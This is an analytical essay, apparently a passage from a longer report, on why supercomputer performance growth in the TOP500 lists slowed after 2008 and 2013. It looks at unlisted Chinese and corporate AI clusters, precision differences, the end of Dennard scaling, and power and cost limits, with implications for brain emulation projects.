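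Growth has slowed more than the editors first projected. In 2015 they expected performance to grow about 100-fold over the next decade or so, based mainly on the 500th machine's growth rate since 2008. At a rate of tenfold every 6.8 years, total performance grows only about 40-fold in 11 years. The editors had only two years of data on the total after its growth slowed, and they warned that growth would slow further when Moore's law did.

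If the total had kept growing at its pre-2013 pace, it would have passed 600 exaflops by November 2026, about thirty times its actual value.

### The fastest machine moves in jumps

The roadmap's supercomputer column projects its emulation dates from Roadrunner, so the most direct comparison is with later record holders, but their curve is the hardest of the three to measure. Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020), in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, found that between 1993 and 2018 a new No. 1 was on average twice as fast as the one it replaced. The wait for a replacement varied widely. ASCI Red, the first machine to pass one teraflops, led seven lists in a row, while Titan led only the November 2012 list.

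Growth did not slow in the first five years after Roadrunner. The record speed rose 33-fold between June 2008 and June 2013, when the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 took the lead. That is tenfold every 3.3 years, faster than the old trend. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the No. 1 machines on the November lists from 1993 to 2014 fitted growth by a factor of 1.89 a year, almost the same as the rate before 2008. Judged only by the record, the roadmap would have looked slightly too pessimistic in 2013.

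Tianhe-2 then led six lists without any increase in speed. The following table shows how much the choice of lists affects the result.

| Start | End | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008, Roadrunner, 1.026 petaflops | June 2026, LineShine, 2,198 petaflops | 5.4 |
| November 2010, Tianhe-1A, 2.566 petaflops | June 2026, LineShine | 5.3 |
| November 2012, Titan, 17.59 petaflops | June 2026, LineShine | 6.5 |
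| June 2013, Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops | June 2026, LineShine | 7.2 |
| November 2015, Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops | June 2026, LineShine | 5.8 |
| June 2013, Tianhe-2 | November 2017, Sunway TaihuLight, 93 petaflops | 10.1 |

Starting one list earlier, with Titan instead of Tianhe-2, cuts the time per tenfold increase from 7.2 years to 6.5. Starting from the last list that Tianhe-2 led instead of the first cuts it to 5.8, even though the machines and speeds are the same. A June 2013 start makes later growth look slower because the record had just risen 13-fold in under three years.

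The 18-year figure of 5.4 years is accurate, but it averages five years of very fast growth with thirteen years of much slower growth, so it doesn't describe either period. It is the right figure for working out how far today's best machine lags behind the roadmap's projection, which started in 2008. The rate since 2013 seems better for projecting forward, although a new technology could change it again.

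The list total gives a steadier measure of that rate because it still includes machines that have lost the record. When LineShine overtook El Capitan, for example, El Capitan's 1.8 exaflops remained in the total. Removing LineShine from the June 2026 list would raise the total's average time to grow tenfold since November 2013 only from 6.7 years to 6.9.

The choice of dates also matters less for the totals than for the fastest machine. Totals are available for November 2013, June 2014, June 2018, June 2024, November 2025 and both lists of 2026. Any two of these at least four years apart give a decade time between 6.2 and 7.2 years. The comparisons since 2013 for the fastest machine, in the table above, range from 5.8 to 10.1 years.

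However, the total is becoming less steady because more of it comes from the few fastest machines. The top ten supplied 37% of it in June 2018 and 53% in June 2026. The fastest machine was about 140 times as fast as the 500th in June 1993, about 170 times as fast in June 2018, and more than 800 times as fast in June 2026. A brain emulation project's prospects therefore depend more than they used to on getting time on one of the few largest machines. The total's growth rate is a fair approximation for those machines but too optimistic for one near the bottom of the list.

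### The two lists of 2026

The June 2026 list looked like a return to faster growth. LineShine entered at No. 1 on its first appearance, becoming the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) put its speed at about 2.2 exaflops, or 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops. It was the fifth machine to reach one exaflops and the first to pass two.

LineShine is unusual among the leading machines of this period because it uses only general-purpose processors, while most of its rivals get much of their speed from graphics chips or similar accelerators. Each processor is a Chinese-designed LX2 with 304 cores running at 1.55 gigahertz. The machine has 13.79 million cores, which works out to 45,360 processors. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) cited early reports of a similar number, about 47,000 in 92 cabinets. The machine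 draws about 42 megawatts, compared with just under 30 for El Capitan.

LineShine is only 22% faster than El Capitan on LINPACK, a small gain for a new record holder. It also came first on HPCG, a benchmark with the data-heavy patterns of many real applications, but ran at 22 petaflops, 1% of its LINPACK speed. On a version of LINPACK that allows lower-precision arithmetic, it came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. TOP500 attributed the modest gain from lower precision to LineShine's lack of accelerators designed for it. A brain model might not need 64-bit arithmetic throughout, in which case LineShine might not be the best machine to run it.

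The list total rose 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops. LineShine's speed equaled nearly 60% of the increase. HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, entered in sixth place and added another 0.57 exaflops.

The November list, by contrast, had an unchanged top ten and only 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) described as the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". Strohmaier and colleagues reported an average of about 190 new machines per list until 2012. At that rate, enough new machines to fill the whole list would arrive in about 16 months, compared with more than nine years at 27 per list.

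Performance still grew, but slowly. Total performance rose by 4.4% and the speed of the 500th machine by 7.3%, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026, in Russian). The fastest new machine, HANGANG at a Korean research institute, came 12th with 342.6 petaflops, equal to about 40% of the increase in total performance.

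It is too early to treat November 2026 as a third bend. The two lists of 2026 together raised the total by 31% in a year, not far below the average of about 40% since 2013. The total also barely grew in early 2014, and then picked up. The shortage of new machines is more striking than the growth figure. Owners may have bought fewer large computers, or bought them and not submitted the results.

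## Did computers slow down, or only the list?

The TOP500 covers only the machines that "happened to submit" results (*Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, The Next Platform, 2025). Growth on the list could therefore have slowed while computers kept improving as before.

Machines missing from the TOP500 list don't explain why the slowdown began, because the large omissions came years after growth slowed in 2008 and 2013. The omissions matter much more for recent years. By 2025, AI clusters probably had more computing power than all 500 listed machines together, even in 64-bit arithmetic. At the lower precision that AI uses, the leading machines have improved faster than the old TOP500 trend.

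### China's unlisted machines

There is little sign that China was holding back its best computers when growth in the list total slowed, since Chinese machines led every list from June 2013 to November 2017. The withholding seems to have begun in 2019. Data Center Dynamics, citing the trade publication HPCwire, reports in *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* that two Chinese systems, running at about 260 and 315 petaflops, were on the provisional list that year but dropped out before publication. Either would have taken first place from the American machine Summit, which ran at 148.6 petaflops. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues write in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that Chinese owners stopped submitting altogether in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions.

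In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that China already had two exascale computers. An anonymous source had told it that Sunway OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, ran LINPACK at 1.05 exaflops in March 2021. At a supercomputing conference that November, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave the same speed for OceanLight. He put the second machine, Tianhe-3, at 1.3 exaflops, a result he had heard about only two days earlier. The fastest machine on the list at the time was Japan's Fugaku, at 442 petaflops.

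All of this evidence is weaker than a TOP500 entry. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the LINPACK benchmark, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that the list had received no benchmark runs from either machine, so their performance "remains a mystery".

The evidence for OceanLight is nonetheless fairly good. Its users described it in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputer applications, which The Next Platform took as proof that the machine was in production. Speeds in such papers can't replace a LINPACK result, because processors run faster at lower precision, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* pointed out. But the hardware fits the reported speed. *New Sunway*, a page of technical notes, lists about 14 teraflops per processor in 64-bit arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues put the number of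 processors above 100,000. The theoretical peak is therefore at least 1.4 exaflops, close to the 1.3 that the anonymous source gave. The figure for Tianhe-3 depends more on Kahaner, although HPCwire said that several sources had corroborated the main details.

If both speeds are right, the missing Chinese entries could account for a little over half of the record's apparent slowdown as of 2021. Before 2008, the record took about 3.5 years to grow tenfold. From Tianhe-2's first appearance in June 2013 to Fugaku in November 2021, the listed record grew tenfold every 7.5 years. With Tianhe-3 in Fugaku's place, the figure is 5.3 years.

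Counting the two unlisted machines no longer changes the overall growth rate, because LineShine is on the list and is faster than either. With or without them, the record grew from June 2013 to June 2026 at a rate that gives a tenfold increase every 7.2 years. Counting them only changes when the growth happened. The record would have risen from 1.3 to 2.2 exaflops between November 2021 and June 2026, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 20 years. An unreported Chinese machine faster than LineShine would change these figures.

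Kahaner also described a third exascale machine, a two-exaflops computer that the Shenzhen centre planned for 2022, though he expected it to be late. LineShine, at the same centre, has about that speed but a different processor, and its developers started on the hardware in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). LineShine may be the result of the earlier plan.

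Counting OceanLight and Tianhe-3 would hardly change the list total. They would add 2.35 exaflops to the 18.74 of June 2026, shortening the time the total has taken to grow tenfold since November 2013 from 6.7 years to 6.5. Returning the total to its earlier trend by November 2026 would take at least 580 more exaflops, equivalent to more than 260 LineShines. Data Center Dynamics mentioned other secret Chinese systems of several hundred petaflops each, but filling that gap would take nearly 2,000 machines of 300 petaflops.

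China has begun to submit systems again, on a small scale. Besides LineShine, the November 2026 list has a new cloud system from China Telecom, with the first Hygon processors on the list since 2018, according to ServerNews. Xinhua counted 18 Chinese systems on that list and 163 American ones.

### Companies' AI clusters

An AI cluster is a group of chips, often tens of thousands, linked to train or run AI models. Companies own most of the largest clusters and have little reason to submit them to the list. Pilz and colleagues point out that a LINPACK run takes machine time and engineers away from more profitable work, and that companies prefer not to reveal the size of their systems to competitors. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 list, is an exception.

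To measure the rest, Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, which the research organisation Epoch AI now maintains. They ran web searches for successive 12-day periods, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. They also drew on company announcements, TOP500 entries with AI chips, and searches by two Chinese-language analysts. A system qualified if it had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time.

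The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It covers the largest systems better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. The growth rates come from 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the dataset when they started operating.

The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. These figures are based on theoretical peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, not measured LINPACK results.

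Much of the growth came from higher spending. The hardware cost of the leading systems rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, so performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, or tenfold in a little over eight years. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a tenfold improvement would take 6.4 years for ordinary computers and 3.7 for supercomputers. The cost estimates are rough (Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten to be within a factor of three of the true cost), but they don't support the idea that computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate.

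Pilz and colleagues compare their growth rate for AI clusters with a factor of 1.45 a year for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023, a figure they take from another paper. That figure looks too low, because performance grew by an average factor of 1.7 a year from the CM-5 in 1993 to LineShine, even with the slowdown included. AI clusters have still grown much faster, but the difference is smaller than the comparison implies.

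Growth has sped up since the dataset ended. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same speed at low precision. In Epoch AI's series, the record stood at 100,000 in September 2024, when the first Colossus cluster took the lead. By late November 2026 it was 1.475 million, so it was still doubling about every seven months. The five largest sites at that time, according to Epoch AI, were:

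| Data centre | Owner | H100 equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Colossus 2 draws about 30 times as much power as LineShine, but a site in this table isn't necessarily one computer. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

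### What the clusters would add to the list

Eagle can be used to estimate how AI clusters would do on LINPACK, because it uses H100s and has a listed result. Pilz and colleagues give its 8-bit speed as 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which equals that of about 14,700 H100s. It ran LINPACK at 561 petaflops, or about 38 teraflops per H100.

The first Colossus had 200,000 H100s and similar chips by March 2025. At 38 teraflops each, they would reach 7.7 exaflops, more than four times the speed of El Capitan. Nobody has published a LINPACK run on that system, and the benchmark may run less efficiently on so many chips. If the estimate is right, the record grew tenfold every 5.0 years between June 2013 and March 2025, compared with every 7.2 years for listed machines up to June 2026. That would leave some of the slowdown, but less than half of it.

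The total changes even more. In March 2025 the dataset contained about a million H100 equivalents in the United States, China and the European Union. At Eagle's rate per H100, they would add up to 39 exaflops, while the whole TOP500 list had less than 15. That estimate is too high, because some AI chips do 64-bit arithmetic very slowly or not at all, but H100s alone supplied more than half of the dataset's performance by mid-2024. Halving the estimate and then adjusting for the dataset's 10–20% coverage gives roughly 100 to 200 exaflops worldwide. The pre-2013 trend would have put the list total at about 240 exaflops.

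By 2025 the world's 64-bit computing capacity may have been within a factor of two or three of the old trend, while the listed total was less than a tenth of that trend. The comparison is loose, because the worldwide capacity is spread over more than 500 machines. The objection is strongest here. The list total is still a good record of scientific supercomputers, but it is no longer a good measure of how much computing exists.

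Unlisted clusters can't explain the early years of the slowdown. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest AI supercomputers in 2019 were government machines such as Summit, which were on the list. By then, the list's total had been growing at its slower rate for six years.

Missing clusters could explain nearly all of the second slowdown, after 2018, in the speed of the 500th machine. The 100th machine on the November 2026 list ran at 22.74 petaflops, about the speed of 600 H100s. Because a cluster that size is small, it seems likely that at least 400 unlisted clusters are as fast or faster. If so, the true 500th machine runs at 22.74 petaflops or more, and the speed at that rank has taken at most 5.6 years to grow tenfold since June 2018, instead of about 14. That is close to the 5.3 years measured between 2008 and 2018. The missing clusters do not affect the first slowdown, in 2008.

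### 64-bit and lower precision

LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, but AI models usually train well on 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. LineShine's theoretical peak, for example, is 2.7 exaflops at 64 bits, 5.4 at 32 bits and 11 at 16 bits, according to Dongarra. AI chips gain much more because they have special circuits for multiplying tables of low-precision numbers. Pilz and colleagues write that speeds at different precisions rose together until chip designers added these circuits, after which low-precision speed rose faster.

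On HPL-MxP, the lower-precision version of LINPACK, a machine corrects its rough answer to 64-bit accuracy at the end. These are some of the results that TOP500 published in June 2026:

| Machine | LINPACK (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
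| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

(TOP500 prints a ratio of 9.6 for El Capitan, using an older LINPACK score of 1.742 exaflops.)

The choice of precision can change which of two supercomputers is faster. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank and uses Nvidia's B200 chips, has less than a third of Fugaku's speed on LINPACK but is 65% faster on the mixed-precision version. An AI company choosing between the two would care little about their LINPACK ranks.

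If El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops counted as the record for June 2026, the average time for a tenfold increase since Tianhe-2 would fall from 7.2 years to 4.8. But this compares a mixed-precision result with a 64-bit one from 2013, so it includes the entire speedup from lowering precision. Designers can't repeat that gain indefinitely, because each number has a limited number of bits to remove.

A fairer test uses the same precision at the start and end of the period. Pilz and colleagues found that, measured at 16 bits, the leading AI supercomputers owned by governments and universities grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025. The TOP500 grew by a factor of 1.91 a year before 2008. The match is partly luck, since the 90% confidence interval for the more recent figure runs from 1.6 to 2.2, but it suggests that public machines kept close to the old pace at low precision over these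 six years. Companies' leading systems exceeded that pace, growing by a factor of 2.7 a year.

In 64-bit arithmetic, by contrast, the newest AI clusters may be no faster than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site had about 110,000 Nvidia B200 chips and 330,000 B300 chips in June 2026. The B300 has very little 64-bit hardware. If one ignores those chips and counts each B200 as equal to an H100, Colossus 2 would have run LINPACK at about 4 exaflops, roughly half the estimate for the first Colossus a year earlier. By November, Colossus 2 was about 70 times as fast as LineShine at 8 bits. Adding AI clusters to the list therefore makes the 64-bit slowdown milder up to 2025, but may do little to offset it after that.

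Gains in low-precision speed may not carry over to models of neurons. Dongarra reports that a LineShine simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the 64-bit peak of the processors it used. Something other than arithmetic was probably limiting its speed, so lower precision might not have helped much.

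## Why did the growth slow?

Supercomputer growth slowed for a physical reason and an economic one. In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage of chips, so each new generation saved less energy than the one before. Builders compensated by using more processors and electricity in each machine, until this became too expensive. Separating the two causes helps with forecasting because money can buy more processors but can't restore the energy savings that came from lowering the voltage.

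### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch, and switching it means charging or discharging a small capacitance. The power this takes is

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times the transistor switches per second, which depends on the chip's clock speed.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for making transistors smaller, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Suppose a designer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, and divides the voltage by k as well. Everything else follows:

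- Capacitance falls by a factor of k. The transistor has k² less area, which lowers the capacitance, but its insulating layer is k times thinner, which raises it.
- Resistance stays the same, because voltage and current both fall by k.
- The clock can run k times faster, because the switching delay is proportional to resistance times capacitance.
- The energy of one switching, C × V², falls by k³.
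- The power of one transistor, which is that energy times f, falls by k².
- The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the energy saved each time a transistor switches exactly matches the energy added by having more transistors that switch faster.

A typical chip generation shrinks transistors to about 70% of their previous length, so k is about 1.4. If a chip uses 100 watts, its successor of the same size has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast on half the power. The successor still uses 100 watts but does about 2.7 times as much switching.

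Horowitz and colleagues add that the industry never followed the rules completely. For example, designers raised clock speeds faster than the rules allowed. According to the chip industry's 2007 roadmap, clock speeds had historically doubled each generation. Smaller transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4, and the rest came from shorter chains of logic between clock ticks. At that pace, power per unit of area rises by about 40% a generation even if the voltage falls on schedule, so chips were already getting hotter before Dennard scaling failed.

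### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, or the transistor switches slowly, so lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, raising the threshold by 0.06 volts cuts the leakage tenfold at best, and many real chips need about 0.1 volts for the same cut. In those chips, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 volts multiplies the leakage by about a hundred. The limit of 0.06 volts comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so making transistors smaller doesn't improve it.

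Mark Bohr, an Intel engineer, pointed out in a 2007 retrospective that Dennard's rules had ignored leakage. That was reasonable in 1974, when threshold voltages were high and leakage was tiny, but thirty years of lowering the thresholds had made leakage a large part of a chip's power use. The insulating layer was also only atoms thick, which left little room to thin it further, and voltages were hard to reduce below about one volt, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

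The table repeats the earlier calculation with the voltage fixed.

| Effect of shrinking by a factor k | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, clock k times faster | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k | 1 |
| Energy per switching | 1/k³ | 1/k | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
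| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |
| A 100-watt chip after one shrink (k = 1.4) | 100 watts | 196 watts | 140 watts |
| The same chip after three shrinks | 100 watts | 753 watts | 274 watts |

Clock speed could in theory rise even faster than in the middle column. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame show that a smaller transistor at constant voltage also has less resistance, so its clock speed could rise by a factor of k². Power per unit of area would then rise by a factor of k³.

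No practical cooling system could keep up with the heat, so chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds. The Next Platform dates the failure of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007. It reported in 2019 that ordinary processors rarely ran much above 3.5 gigahertz.

Giving up faster clocks wasn't enough by itself, because power still rises by 40% with each shrink, as the last column shows. The underlying problem is that the energy used per switching operation falls by a factor of only 1.4 each generation at fixed voltage, compared with 2.7 under Dennard scaling. If a generation takes two years, the work done per joule improves by 18% a year at fixed voltage, compared with 66% under Dennard scaling.

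### More processors instead of faster ones

Transistors kept shrinking after the mid-2000s, and chipmakers used the extra room to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. According to The Next Platform, doubling the clock speed reliably doubles the speed of a program, but doubling the number of cores does so only if the work splits almost perfectly between them. Textbook data in lecture slides from Simon Fraser University show that performance growth for individual processors fell to about 12% a year after 2011 and later to 3–4%.

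LINPACK splits very well, so the TOP500 didn't register this loss. Strohmaier and colleagues measured LINPACK speed per socket, meaning per processor chip regardless of how many cores it has. They used only machines new to each list, and left out those with accelerators or other special processors. Speed per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year throughout, because additional cores made up for cores that had stopped getting faster. The number of sockets per machine did change:

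| Period | Speed per socket, yearly factor | Sockets per machine, yearly factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2008 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| After 2008 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.55 |

The products of growth in chip speed and growth in chip count are close to the list's own growth rates before 2008 and, for the 500th machine, afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied about 60% of the growth before 2008 and about 85% after, and additional chips supplied the rest. Nearly all of the slowdown at the bottom of the list came from slower growth in the number of sockets per machine.

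That result casts doubt on Strohmaier's 2019 explanation that the failure of Dennard scaling slowed growth. He argued that many machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which put off buying new hardware or bought less of it when it offered a disappointing improvement for its price. In his own earlier data, however, speed per socket improved just as fast after 2008 as before.

The most likely way to reconcile the two is that LINPACK overstates how well chips with many cores run other software. A company whose software made poor use of the extra cores would have gained much less than 45% a year, and would have had less reason to buy. The newer sockets may also have cost more to buy and run, though the article doesn't examine this. The Next Platform notes that growth stayed slow long after the economy recovered from the recession that began in 2007, which some people had blamed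 for the slowdown.

Growth in the number of sockets would have had to slow eventually anyway. If it had continued at 29% a year, a typical machine would have had about 100 times as many sockets in 2026 as in 2008.

Designers of the largest machines also added parallelism with accelerators, mostly graphics chips, whose many simple cores do more arithmetic per watt than a general-purpose processor. Sim and colleagues counted 19 TOP500 machines with accelerators in 2011 and 139 in late 2018. *TX-Digital Twin* (2026) reports 237 in 2025, up from 194 a year earlier. Günsch, in *445.000 im Durchschnitt*, put the average TOP500 machine of November 2026 at 445,000 cores and attributed the increase to accelerators. Parallelism has also grown inside each core. LineShine has no separate accelerators, but its LINPACK result works out to about 100 operations per core per clock cycle.

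Sim and colleagues found that, among machines ranked in the top five between 2009 and 2018, those with accelerators averaged 5.5 gigaflops per watt and the rest averaged 1.1. Part of that gap is due to age, since most of the accelerated machines were newer. Of two 2012 machines in their data, Titan, which had accelerators, reached 2.14 gigaflops per watt, and Sequoia, which didn't, reached 2.18. The advantage was clearer by 2017, when Piz Daint, which had accelerators, was about two and a half times as efficient as Cori, which didn't. The Next Platform suggested that switching to accelerators helped the largest machines stay on trend after 2008, but that such a switch works only once, because accelerators' clock speeds aren't rising either.

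More arithmetic units also do little for a program that spends most of its time and energy fetching data. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), reading memory takes 130 to 23,000 times as much energy per bit as adding two integers, depending on where the memory is. Memory speed has also fallen relative to arithmetic speed in the fastest machines. BlueGene/L could read 1.2 bytes from memory per floating-point operation at peak speed, while Summit, about a decade later, could read 0.13. Strohmaier and colleagues describe LINPACK as very insensitive to memory speed, so progress for data-heavy programs has probably been slower than the growth shown in the TOP500 curves.

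### Power and purchase cost

The speed of the fastest machine equals its power consumption times its efficiency in FLOPS per watt. Three record holders show how much each factor contributed to growth before and after the 2013 slowdown.

| Machine | Speed (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Efficiency (gigaflops per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.026 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 33.86 | 17.8 | 1.9 |
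| LineShine, 2026 | 2,198 | 42 | 52 |

Roadrunner's efficiency figure comes from Sim and colleagues. Tianhe-2's power figure comes from Feldman, who wrote kilowatts but must have meant megawatts. The other efficiencies and Roadrunner's power were calculated by division.

Between Roadrunner and Tianhe-2 the record rose 33-fold, as efficiency improved by a factor of 4.3 and power consumption grew by a factor of 7.6. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine it rose 65-fold, as efficiency improved by a factor of 27 and power consumption grew by a factor of only 2.4. Annual growth in efficiency fell slightly, from about 34% to 29%, while annual growth in power consumption fell from about 50% to 7%.

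The record therefore grew more slowly after 2013 mainly because machines nearly stopped getting bigger. Three machines are a small sample, but choosing a different recent machine wouldn't change this conclusion much. El Capitan, for example, achieves about 60 gigaflops per watt, slightly more than LineShine, and uses less power.

In both periods, better designs made efficiency improve faster than the 18% a year that shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would give on its own, but it still improved much more slowly than the 66% a year of ideal Dennard scaling. In the first period, builders made up the difference by using more electricity. If power use had kept growing by 50% a year after Tianhe-2, the fastest machine of June 2026 would have used about 3.5 gigawatts. By comparison, Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, uses about 1.2 gigawatts for computing.

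Public laboratories had good reasons to stop well short of that. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Roadrunner around the clock would cost about $2 million a year and running LineShine about $37 million. Feldman also describes a more abrupt limit, the capacity of the building. A computing centre that reaches it has to put up a bigger building, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing from a cloud company. Planners meant the first exascale machines to draw no more than 20 to 30 megawatts, and Feldman expected this to keep their number to a handful.

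The power limit is also hard to change quickly. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026), in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, point out that a company can design and build a large data centre in months, while a new power plant or transmission line often takes much longer. Unless a project generates its own electricity, its power supply is often fixed years before anyone settles the computer's design.

Purchase prices have risen too. Roadrunner cost about $100 million. The chipmaker AMD is developing two machines under a $1 billion deal with the US Department of Energy, and the first, Lux, entered the November 2026 TOP500 list in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

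Budgets have grown slowly by comparison. Feldman reported that the market analysts Hyperion forecast in 2012 that spending on supercomputer servers would rise by 7.3% a year, and in 2017 that it would rise by 5.8% a year. These rates are close to the 7% a year at which ordinary TOP500 machines gained sockets after 2008, and to the 7% annual growth in the power of record holders after 2013. These figures cover different machines and periods, so their agreement is partly luck, but one would expect it if budgets determined the size of machines and the price of a socket stayed roughly level.

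For decades buyers could also rely on transistors getting cheaper, but that has become less dependable. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) listed rising semiconductor costs among the reasons faster supercomputers had become harder to afford. *HPC In An AI World* (Reed, 2026) says that each further shrink brings "smaller, more expensive, and more specialized gains", and that the cost of new chip factories has risen faster than projected. Only a few companies and national consortia can still afford to build the most advanced factories.

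### Older machines

Owners have also kept their machines longer. The average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months in 2008 to more than 15 in 2013, according to The Next Platform. In June 2015 TOP500 called the age of the ten fastest machines unprecedented. Feldman found in 2017 that the average system stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008.

However, longer service is a weak explanation for such a long slowdown. If every owner replaces a machine after six years instead of four, the list's total falls below its trend once and then grows as fast as before, because each replacement makes up for the longer wait. At the old growth rate, an increase of seven or eight months in average age would leave the total about a third below its trend, but by November 2026 it was about 97% below.

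Slower growth itself causes part of the change. A machine leaves the list when 500 others are faster, and that takes longer if new machines improve more slowly. Owners also gain less from replacing a machine when the next one isn't much better.

### Competition from AI data centres

AI companies can't have caused the original slowdown, because their clusters were still small in 2013, but they may be causing another one. Scientific laboratories once bought the earliest and largest installations of new hardware, which gave them some influence over chip design. Dongarra and colleagues write that this is no longer possible. Reed says of scientific computing that "we in HPC [high-performance computing] are poor and our market is small." Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design many of the most advanced AI chips themselves, and often reserve the newest ones for their own teams or a few partners.

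Memory has become scarce. Chip factories have shifted production towards the fast memory used in AI accelerators, and the price of DDR5, the ordinary kind, rose fivefold between September 2025 and August 2026, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) warns that the shortage could slow AI development. A human-scale brain model needs petabytes of memory, so the shortage would directly affect any project planning one.

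AI demand has also changed the chips that laboratories can buy. Dongarra and colleagues compare the peak speeds of three generations of Nvidia accelerators, in teraflops:

| Chip | 64-bit matrix arithmetic | 16-bit matrix arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 989 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 |
| Vera Rubin | 33 | 4,000 |

A laboratory that replaced each H200 with a Rubin chip would get four times the speed at 16 bits but half the speed at 64 bits. Nvidia's answer is to have the chip emulate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many low-precision operations. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) describes this as the company's official route to 64-bit matrix performance on its next scientific machines. If this works well, LINPACK-style calculations could again speed up along with AI chips, but programs limited by memory would benefit much less.

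Recent lists are consistent with AI companies crowding laboratories out, but they don't prove it. The November 2025 list had 45 new machines with a combined theoretical peak of 1.48 exaflops. The Next Platform estimated that about twice as much capacity was added in June 2025, and nearly three times as much in November 2024. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributed the record low of 27 new machines in November 2026 to AI data centres taking new hardware. However, the November 2024 figure was unusually high because American national laboratories were replacing their leading machines, and unsubmitted results could explain some of the later shortage of new machines.

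AI spending also helps scientific computing, because it pays for the development of accelerators that laboratories could not have funded alone. Reed notes that Google built seven generations of its own AI chip during the American programme to build exascale computers.

### Could the old growth rate return?

More efficient chips alone are unlikely to bring back the old rate. With power held constant, efficiency would have to improve by about 90% a year, compared with roughly 30% a year since 2008. Even ideal Dennard scaling would give only 66% a year. The old trend depended partly on machines getting bigger, so it could not have continued indefinitely without growing budgets, regardless of how transistors improved.

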